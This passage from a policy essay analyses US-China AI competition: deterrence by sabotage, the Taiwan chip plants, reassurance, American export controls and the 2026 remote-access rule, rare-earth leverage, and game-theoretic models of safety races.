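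Threats of retaliation could also undermine the threat of sabotage. Hatz cites a 2022 suggestion by Seth Baum and others that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Such threats would protect the data centres that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work. If both governments meant their threats, a cyberattack on an American training run could lead to American retaliation, and then to a larger conflict that neither had planned.

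*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that sabotage may get harder. Wealthy developers with state support could learn to resist cyberattacks, and AI-assisted surveillance could expose foreign agents. Deterrence would then rest on missile strikes alone, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. A government would have to choose between risking nuclear war and letting its rival continue, and the rival might reasonably expect it to do nothing.

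*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would reduce some of this uncertainty by writing the threat of force into a treaty. The draft allows "Protective Actions", including narrowly targeted airstrikes, against a state that tries to build superintelligence, but only after diplomacy has failed and only until the danger is gone. Stating the rules openly could prevent some mistakes and misuse. Enforcing them against a nuclear power would still require someone to strike it, so the threat would be clearer but not much more credible.

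MAIM is most convincing as a description of why governments will want to spy on and interfere with each other's AI projects. It can keep the peace only if both countries can see inside each other's projects, agree on what is forbidden and tolerate an attack on their own data centres. The United States and China had met none of these conditions by December 2026.

### Taiwan and its chip plants

Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and does not rule out force. The United States sells weapons to Taiwan but deliberately leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island. The dispute is much older than Taiwan's chip industry, which could either restrain China or give it another reason to attack.

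The journalist Craig Addison set out the argument for restraint in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. An invasion would probably stop production at Taiwan's chip plants, and China's electronics industry depends on those chips, so even a victory would be very expensive. Other countries depend on the plants too, which gives the United States and its allies a stronger reason to defend the island. In the model's terms, the plants raise the cost of war for China and lower its chance of winning.

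Both effects may be getting weaker. American export controls already keep TSMC's best AI chips from most Chinese buyers, so China has less to lose if production stops. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and *Superintelligence Strategy* urges the United States to manufacture more of its AI chips at home to avoid the risks in Taiwan. More domestic production would protect American companies from the effects of a war, but it would also give Washington less reason to prevent one.

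The plants might invite an attack in two ways. The simpler is that China would want to capture them, but this is a weak motive because the plants need a constant supply of foreign equipment, materials and software. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader would find them inoperable. In a 2021 article, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants if China invaded.

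China might instead want to deny the chips to the United States. Most of Nvidia's output depends on Taiwan, so stopping the plants there would greatly slow the growth of America's advantage. Huawei produces far less, but it could continue to get its chips from factories on the mainland. If Chinese leaders came to believe that compute would decide the future balance of power, they could see this as a reason to act early.

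Denial has serious drawbacks too. The United States would keep its existing chips, and with them its large lead in compute. An attack on Taiwan would therefore affect a contest lasting years but would do little to stop an American company months away from superintelligence. To stop such a company, China would have to disable data centres in the United States. An invasion or blockade would also risk a war with the United States and its allies and would damage China's own economy. Denial could add to the other reasons for using force, but it seems unlikely to be enough by itself.

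The plants also make a peaceful settlement harder. Fearon explains that bargaining can fail when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon later showed that such disputes need not end in war if territory can change hands in small pieces, each with a small effect on the balance of power. Powell shows that the danger returns when a single concession would shift that balance suddenly and by a large amount.

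Chinese control of Taiwan could cause such a jump, because Beijing could then decide who received most of the world's best chips. An American president who cared nothing about Taiwan's democracy might still refuse to let China take the island, even if China promised to keep supplying chips, because the promise would be hard to enforce. Producing more chips elsewhere would weaken Taiwan's protection, but it would also make the jump smaller and so could make the island less important to the balance of power. It is unclear which effect would be greater.

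A crisis might also turn into war because each side could gain an advantage by striking first. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division is stable if attacking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If war costs each side 20% of the value of what is in dispute, the advantage would have to be more than 40 percentage points. Fearon doubts that it is often that large, or that it was in 1914, but a smaller advantage still reduces the range of deals that both sides would keep. In his 2026 lecture, he described large first-strike incentives among the forces now in the western Pacific.

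AI could make these incentives worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders may have to decide quickly while sorting through huge amounts of AI-generated information, and that a cyberattack might have disabled some of their forces without their knowledge. They argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger claim that China would invade for the chips. Nationalism and the military balance already make Taiwan dangerous, and competition over AI gives each side more to lose by backing down.

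### How a leader could reassure its rival

A fairly small concession can be enough to prevent a war, so the commitment problem is mainly about whether the declining state trusts the rising state to keep making it. In the first row of the table, fighting is worth 4.0 to the declining state and peace 3.7. The rising state could close this gap by promising an extra 0.033, or about 3% of the stake, in every later period, which is far less than the losses from war.

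Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise if it expected to gain a decisive advantage from AI. By restraint, they mean a country's decision not to threaten its rivals' survival even though it could. The United States would show restraint to protect itself, since even a war it would probably win could be disastrous.

AI may make it harder to trust a government's promise of restraint. A penalty large enough to restrain a government today may be trivial once AI has made it much richer and more powerful. Governments also change, so Beijing might trust one president and still worry about the next. Even people who were sincere when they made the promise could change their intentions once they had great power.

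Making a sacrifice to show good intentions does not solve either problem. In Patell and Guest's model, an American government may be restrained or aggressive, and China has to decide whether to attack before it knows which. An aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it will make the same sacrifice, wait until it has a decisive advantage and then use it. A promise can work if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by doing so. Damage to America's reputation would probably be much too small a penalty.

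The paper suggests several steps Washington could take soon. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand earlier notice of covert operations and more say over first strikes, and the Pentagon could report more fully on secret weapons derived from AI. Each step would make a sudden attack a little harder to prepare or hide. But a later government could reverse most of them, and new rules for AI weapons might convince Beijing that such weapons were about to arrive.

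The more ambitious proposals try to enforce the promise physically. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Engineers could also build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or systems that automatically shut down important American assets after an American first strike. All of these could fail if someone deceived the sensors or secretly built replacements. Patell and Guest acknowledge that Washington is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today.

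However, complete trust may be unnecessary. China's worst fear depends on three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States will use it to destroy China's independence. Suppose China thinks the first has a 60% chance of being true, and that each of the others has a 60% chance if those before it are true. The combined probability would be about 22%, above the one-in-six threshold for attacking in the earlier example. If reassurance lowered the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way to 40%, the total would fall to about 14%, and China would no longer attack. The percentages are invented, but they show why modest measures could matter while so much about superintelligence is uncertain.

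Promises of restraint do not reduce the risk that a country loses control of its own AI, the third risk in Rendall and colleagues' paper, after losing the race and provoking a war. Even if China completely trusted American intentions, it might still want to stop an unsafe American project. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share methods for keeping AI under control even if China offers nothing in return, since no country benefits from a rival losing control of its AI. Similarly, during the Cold War, Washington told Moscow about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

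They also argue that Washington should stop presenting AI as a race, because China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence and American rhetoric could persuade it to start. Washington would give up little by changing its rhetoric, but the change would not reassure Beijing for long if American companies kept trying to build superintelligence as fast as they could.

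## What have export controls done to the balance?

American export controls have left China with far fewer AI chips than it would otherwise have. Their effect on Chinese models is harder to see, since the best ones still trail American models by only about seven months. The controls also gave Beijing a reason to retaliate. In 2025 it used its hold on rare earth metals to get one new American restriction suspended and another relaxed.

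### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It judges some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which means the applicant can expect a refusal.

The main threshold for AI chips is based on total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more generally needs a licence to be exported to China. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A lower limit applies to chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise combine several small chips to replace a controlled one.

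The Bureau of Industry and Security also restricts the machines that make chips. A handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make the best ones, and the Dutch and Japanese governments adopted similar restrictions in 2023. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more machines and to some high-bandwidth memory, the component that now limits Huawei's production.

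Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, where American law would not normally apply. But under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for a chip made abroad with certain American software or machinery, as if the chip had come from the United States. TSMC depends on American equipment, so it needs a US licence to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese company. Other leading chipmakers depend on American equipment too, which makes the rule hard to avoid.

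Some rules depend on who will use an item or what they will use it for. The Entity List names organisations that need a licence for goods other buyers can get freely. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the chip licence requirement depends on where a buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by opening an office abroad. "D:5" is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China.

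The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Global networks tend to form around a few hubs, because everyone gains from using the supplier or system that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut its rivals off from it (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). Chip controls work mainly as a chokepoint, but the US government also learns from licence applications and customer checks who is acquiring compute.

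### From the first controls to the H200

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections in two new products for China, the A800 and H800. A year after the first controls, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection limit, which brought both products under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory.

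These redesigns kept a large legal trade going. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its own. The controls had lowered the quality of the chips Chinese companies could buy, but Nvidia was still their main supplier.

American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence, but in July it agreed to let them resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from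 buying the chip.

In December Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200. It is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia has received POs from Chinese customers*, which puts the government's share of the revenue at 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter can certify several things:

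- Sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- Total shipments to China will be no more than half of what American customers have received.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample of the chips in the United States before export.
- The buyer will check who uses the chips remotely.

Export controls are intended mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals, and they can apply to AI models as well as chips. According to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (2026), the Commerce Department used them on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic, an American company, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

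### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the new rule narrows this position. BIS now controls the supply of chips to a data centre based on whom the centre serves.

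A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country on the D:5 list. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. The requirement also applies to resales, and to an owner who starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips for another purpose. Export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement just by not asking who will use the chips.

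A limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200, so 760 H200s would need about five months for the same job. A Chinese customer could try to stay under the limit by dividing its work among several sites, so BIS counts data centres as one if they share resources and work as a unit. Separate sites would still be of some use for answering users' questions, which needs fewer chips working together, but much less for training a large model.

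The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Stan also notes an exemption for recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

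BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive without a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule already applies because it is an interim final rule.

American officials cannot easily switch off a data centre in another country, so operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to any business that needs each new generation of Nvidia chips. Governments that tolerate evasion may also face penalties, including restrictions on their exports to the United States. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether past arrangements were legal are open to dispute, so affected companies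 may challenge them.

The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for AI model weights. It also makes it harder for chip factories to treat designs from certain foreign companies as harmless, which should hinder Chinese designers from ordering AI chips through front companies.

Unusually, BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, had put the Commerce Department under pressure. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. BIS announced the rule the day Trump left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China strongly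 opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed.

Under the rule and the H200 decision, a Chinese company may get a licence to install thousands of H200s in Shanghai, but faces a presumption of denial if it wants to buy the same chips for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Washington can inspect a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in China, so security alone does not explain the difference. The US government's share of H200 revenue may be part of the reason.

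### What the controls have cost each side

We can only roughly estimate how many chips China would have without the controls. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other restricted markets had been contributing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Chinese companies were still buying a fifth of that, they would receive 4.6 million this year, more than double China's entire estimated stock of about 2 million.

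That calculation is generous, because it assumes Beijing would have allowed the purchases and Chinese companies could have paid for them as easily as American ones. But even a quarter of that number would exceed the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei. So the controls have probably deprived China of a great deal of compute, although the size of the loss is an inference.

The figures behind the other claims about the controls are a mixture of records and estimates.

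| Subject | What records show | What analysts estimate or infer |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling up to the end of 2025 | Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | About 660,000, with a wide range |
| Servers sent from Malaysia to China, 2024–25 | China recorded $3.8 billion of imports; Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports | Smuggling explains the gap |
| Compute that Chinese companies own or rent | No complete count | 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million |
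| H200 sales to China, May–July 2026 | Less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue | Beijing limited the orders |
| H20 restrictions in 2025 | Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and could not ship another $2.5 billion of chips | $8 billion of lost revenue in the following quarter |

The smuggling totals come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The documented cases alone equal about a quarter of what China made or acquired legally. The Malaysian trade figures, also from Epoch AI, are suggestive, but two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records as well as trade data and identified three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips. In one, universities and research institutes acquire the chips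 directly. It seems safe to conclude that enforcement has had serious gaps, but their size is unclear.

Renting compute abroad may have weakened the controls even more than smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds chips in China to capacity rented abroad, for a total of 2.8 million. It finds that most of this comes from domestic chips and rented capacity, and less from smuggling and legal imports. A companion ChinaTalk article starts from the work that Chinese AI companies need to do and reaches almost the same figure. This is weak confirmation, because its writer already knew the first figure and admits to a good deal of guessing. If rented capacity is as large as the first article suggests, the November rule could considerably reduce Chinese access to compute, but its effects will not be measurable until well after the February deadline.

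Estimates of Huawei's output also differ, which affects how much H200 sales would matter. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, calculates that the January rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture in 2026. By Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output, the exports would provide only slightly more computing power than Huawei's chips, but full use of the licences would still have roughly doubled China's new supply.

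Chinese companies have bought very few H200s. In the spring, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported purchase orders from many Chinese customers. By May, Washington had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but none had received any chips, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026), which cites Beijing's security concerns and the American conditions. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported the first deliveries in August. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, less than 1% of $89 billion would buy fewer than 30,000 chips, or 3% of what the rule might allow. Nvidia's November forecast still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

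The low sales are well documented, but the motive is less certain. Beijing may want to reserve the market for Huawei, or may fear that Washington could tamper with the chips. Chinese buyers may also dislike having to disclose their remote users to the US government. American refusals to sell cannot explain all of China's present shortage, because Washington has offered chips that China has not taken.

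American companies have lost money to export controls, but the losses look small beside the industry's growth. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Data Center Revenue Surges to $39.1B Despite China Export Hit* reports the losses from the H20 restrictions in a quarter when Nvidia's total revenue was $44.1 billion. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and could not easily sell it elsewhere, so most of that money was lost. Other customers have bought nearly all the newer chips TSMC could make, so chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China can go to buyers elsewhere, such as in Texas. Nvidia's total revenue had reached $115.8 billion by the quarter ending in October 2026.

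Nvidia's sales by country are a poor guide to the damage from export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's sales billed to China fell to $2.8 billion in mid-2025 from $3.7 billion a year earlier, while sales billed to Singapore rose 80% to $10.1 billion. Nvidia said that almost all the products billed to Singapore went elsewhere, and that the controlled data-centre products among them were for American customers. A longer-term loss could be more important, because Chinese programmers who have rebuilt their software around Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia's even if they can.

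### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. They are fairly common, but refining them is difficult and polluting, and China does about 90% of it. China therefore controls a hub of its own, in Farrell and Newman's sense.

In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs sharply, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Within weeks some carmakers had to halt production lines. At talks in London in June, China promised to issue licences faster and the United States agreed to lift restrictions on chip-design software and other exports. Lutnick said in July that the resumption of H20 sales, which Washington had restricted on grounds of national security, was part of the deal on magnets.

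The second round was larger. On 30 September BIS published a rule extending the Entity List to any company at least half owned by one already on it, which would have added thousands of Chinese firms. On 9 October Beijing announced much wider rare earth controls. These were in effect China's own foreign direct product rule, since foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff in reply.

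Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended its October controls for a year, and Washington suspended the ownership rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The main chip controls and China's April licensing requirements stayed in place. Rare earths therefore gave Beijing enough leverage to stop Washington from adding restrictions, at least for a time, but not enough to make it remove the controls built up since 2022.

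Farrell and Newman's argument implies that both chokepoints will weaken with use. A country that has lost access once has a strong reason to build an alternative, even an expensive one. The United States and its partners are now paying for new mines, refineries and magnet factories, and China is paying for new chip factories. The balance of leverage will depend partly on which alternative is ready first. Magnets are probably easier to replace than the most advanced chips, but a new mine and refinery can still take many years.

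Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) explains why such disputes might become dangerous. His trade expectations theory holds that dependence on trade can encourage peace or war, according to whether leaders expect the trade to continue. If they do, they have a good reason to avoid a conflict that would end it. If they expect to be cut off, they may use force while they are still strong. In 1941 Japan depended on the United States for most of its oil, and the American embargo that summer helped persuade its leaders to go to war.

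Chips are less urgent for China than oil was for Japan, whose navy could not have kept operating without it. China can still make ordinary chips and train competitive models on the AI chips it already has. Japan could also seize oil fields in the Dutch East Indies, whereas TSMC's plants would probably stop working if China invaded Taiwan. The theory may still help to explain China's weak demand for the H200. Within a few months in 2025, Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China and then allowed them again. A government that expects another reversal has good reason to avoid depending on American chips, even when the current offer is attractive.

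### A safe lead or a spur to self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls believe that compute will matter more as AI improves. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale. He says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, even if China solves its memory problem.

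The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million is three times the maximum that the Institute for Progress thinks the January rule permits, and actual sales have been tiny. The example still shows how much the limits matter, since a later president could raise them and Beijing could change its mind about buying.

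The safety argument for export controls is that a larger lead would let American developers delay a dangerous model for testing without worrying that a Chinese company will release a similar one first. It would also give them more time to correct mistakes. This would be a considerable benefit if developers used the lead that way, but they might simply compete with one another, and export controls by themselves do not require any of them to slow down. The evidence that the controls have lengthened the lead in models is also weak, because China has needed only a small part of its compute to train models a few months behind the frontier.

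The technology analyst Paul Triolo makes much of the case against the controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review. He thinks Washington took an idea meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other criminals and applied it to a country whose companies are among the world's leaders. By his account, the controls have cost chipmakers and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, while Huawei has set out to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China. He also argues that leading Chinese developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military, so the controls deny China the medical, scientific and environmental benefits of AI to prevent a military advantage that may never exist.

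Much of Triolo's evidence that the controls have failed comes from DeepSeek. The company trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to be legal under the 2022 rule. Its success therefore mainly shows a weakness in that rule, which BIS had fixed before V3 appeared. The cost estimate is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's rapid growth, although equipment makers with large Chinese sales may have suffered more.

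His argument about self-reliance is stronger. As supporters of the controls often point out, China was already trying to make its own chips before 2022. But Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them, and in 2024 they received about five for every one that Huawei made. When Washington removed the better product, it gave Huawei customers, revenue and thousands of programmers with a reason to fix its software. So far, the controls on equipment and memory have kept Huawei from turning that advantage into large output. Supporters can reasonably conclude that the equipment controls matter more than the chip controls, since selling chips to China would do little to stop its factories from catching up later.

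Triolo also argues that treating AI as a race for decisive advantage prevents cooperation on safety and could lead Beijing to act against Taiwan if American companies seemed close to AGI. The wording of the November rule makes this concern easier to understand. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its aim of denying companies from countries of concern the use of American chips to "train advanced SI models". This aim covers civilian research as well as weapons, so Beijing has reason to see the policy as an attempt to hold back its economy.

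Supporters of the controls reply that a rival with more compute would not necessarily be more cooperative, and that China might have little reason to negotiate over AI if it could buy everything it needed. The events of 2025 give some support to both positions. Pressure on each side led to a truce, but China applied its pressure by threatening rare earth supplies, and the agreement only postponed the newest restrictions. It did not show that either government would accept less than it could get by using its chokepoint.

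Relaxing the controls may no longer reverse their effects. Triolo's argument would once have supported selling China good chips, because a dependent customer has less reason to build its own industry. But Beijing has held back from the H200 even though Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand. To restore that dependence, Washington would probably have to make a much more durable promise than a licence it can withdraw, but Beijing now expects American policy to change again.

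## Does the rivalry weaken AI safety rules at home?

Rivalry with China has made binding safety rules harder to pass in the United States, but it has also led Washington to inspect American models and sometimes hold them back. By December 2026 Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier models. China has had binding rules on AI services for several years, although they mostly govern what companies offer to the public, not what they build and use internally. People in both countries worry that a developer that spends too much time or money on safety may lose its place to one that does not.

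### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model. In the simplest case, two teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

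A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by a gap Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

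s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader picks the highest safety that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1.

| Gap between the teams | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.8 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

A close race is dangerous because the follower could win by giving up only a little safety, so the leader cuts its own safety first. The leader wins in every row of the table, and taking the extra risk only protects it against a rival that never overtakes it. The percentages are far too high to be forecasts, since the model allows a team to abandon safety completely, but the direction of the effect is clear.

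The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. If enmity is at its maximum and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows even its own capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut corners if they find they are evenly matched. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run from 0 to 1, however, the risk is higher when each team knows only its own capability (56%) than when each knows both (42%).

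The more capable team always wins this race, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version a state's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−mk),

where k is its lead in score (here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity) and m is how decisive the race is. At m = 2, a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time, and at m = 20 it wins 88% of the time. Races usually become more dangerous as m rises, because each small sacrifice of safety buys a larger chance of victory. Knowing the rival's position makes things worse only in very decisive races, above about m = 6 in their main example. In less decisive ones it helps, since a state that learns it is far behind may stop racing.

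In a variant of the model, the loser also tests dangerous systems. Each state then bears some of the risk from its rival's carelessness whatever it does itself, so both invest less in safety. This variant seems to fit AI better than the original, since a Chinese company could lose control of an AI system without ever having led the field.

Their historical evidence is mixed. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, but by 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had built four. This is a good example of racing on false information, but it concerns how many missiles a state built, not how carefully it built them. The Manhattan Project is a better example. Its physicists calculated that an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere,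 but some were still worried when the first test went ahead, and fear of a German bomb was one reason for the hurry.

A large American lead may not always be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same research, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high, because a desperate follower may prefer to gamble.

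Restricting a rival can also make the leader less safe, even if it widens the lead, because it may raise enmity. In the first model, the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity. If a restriction widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.25 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would fall from 0.40 to 0.33.

The race among American developers may be more dangerous than the race with China. Chinese AI models trail American ones by about seven months, but the leading American developers are usually much closer to one another than that. The race model would therefore predict more corner-cutting among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google than between any of them and DeepSeek. The US government can address the domestic race on its own, because a rule that binds every American company removes each one's fear that the others will go faster.

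### "Beating China" as a case against rules

American politicians and companies have often used the international race as a reason not to make AI safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win in AI. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. Rendall and colleagues note that in September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" after Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace.

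Abiri tests the argument on its own terms by asking whether deregulation would make a country more secure. To do so, deregulation would have to produce a lasting lead, speed up innovation and add more security than it takes away. Abiri rejects all three claims. The evidence against a lasting lead is that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages are a poor measure of the gap, but the seven-month lag supports much the same conclusion.

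On innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. The comparison is weaker for frontier AI, because a carmaker that meets an emissions standard a few months late loses some sales, while a delay of a few months would erase most of the American lead in AI. The third objection is the strongest. If deregulation lets more people use AI to design biological weapons, it also endangers the country that deregulated, whichever country leads in AI.

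None of this shows that fear of China causes weak regulation. Companies had commercial reasons to oppose rules long before competition with China entered the debate, and the Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, so appeals to that competition don't always persuade lawmakers. They probably matter most at the federal level, where opponents of a rule can argue that it would help China.

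### Early access and voluntary promises

The rivalry has also given Washington reasons to look more closely at American models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

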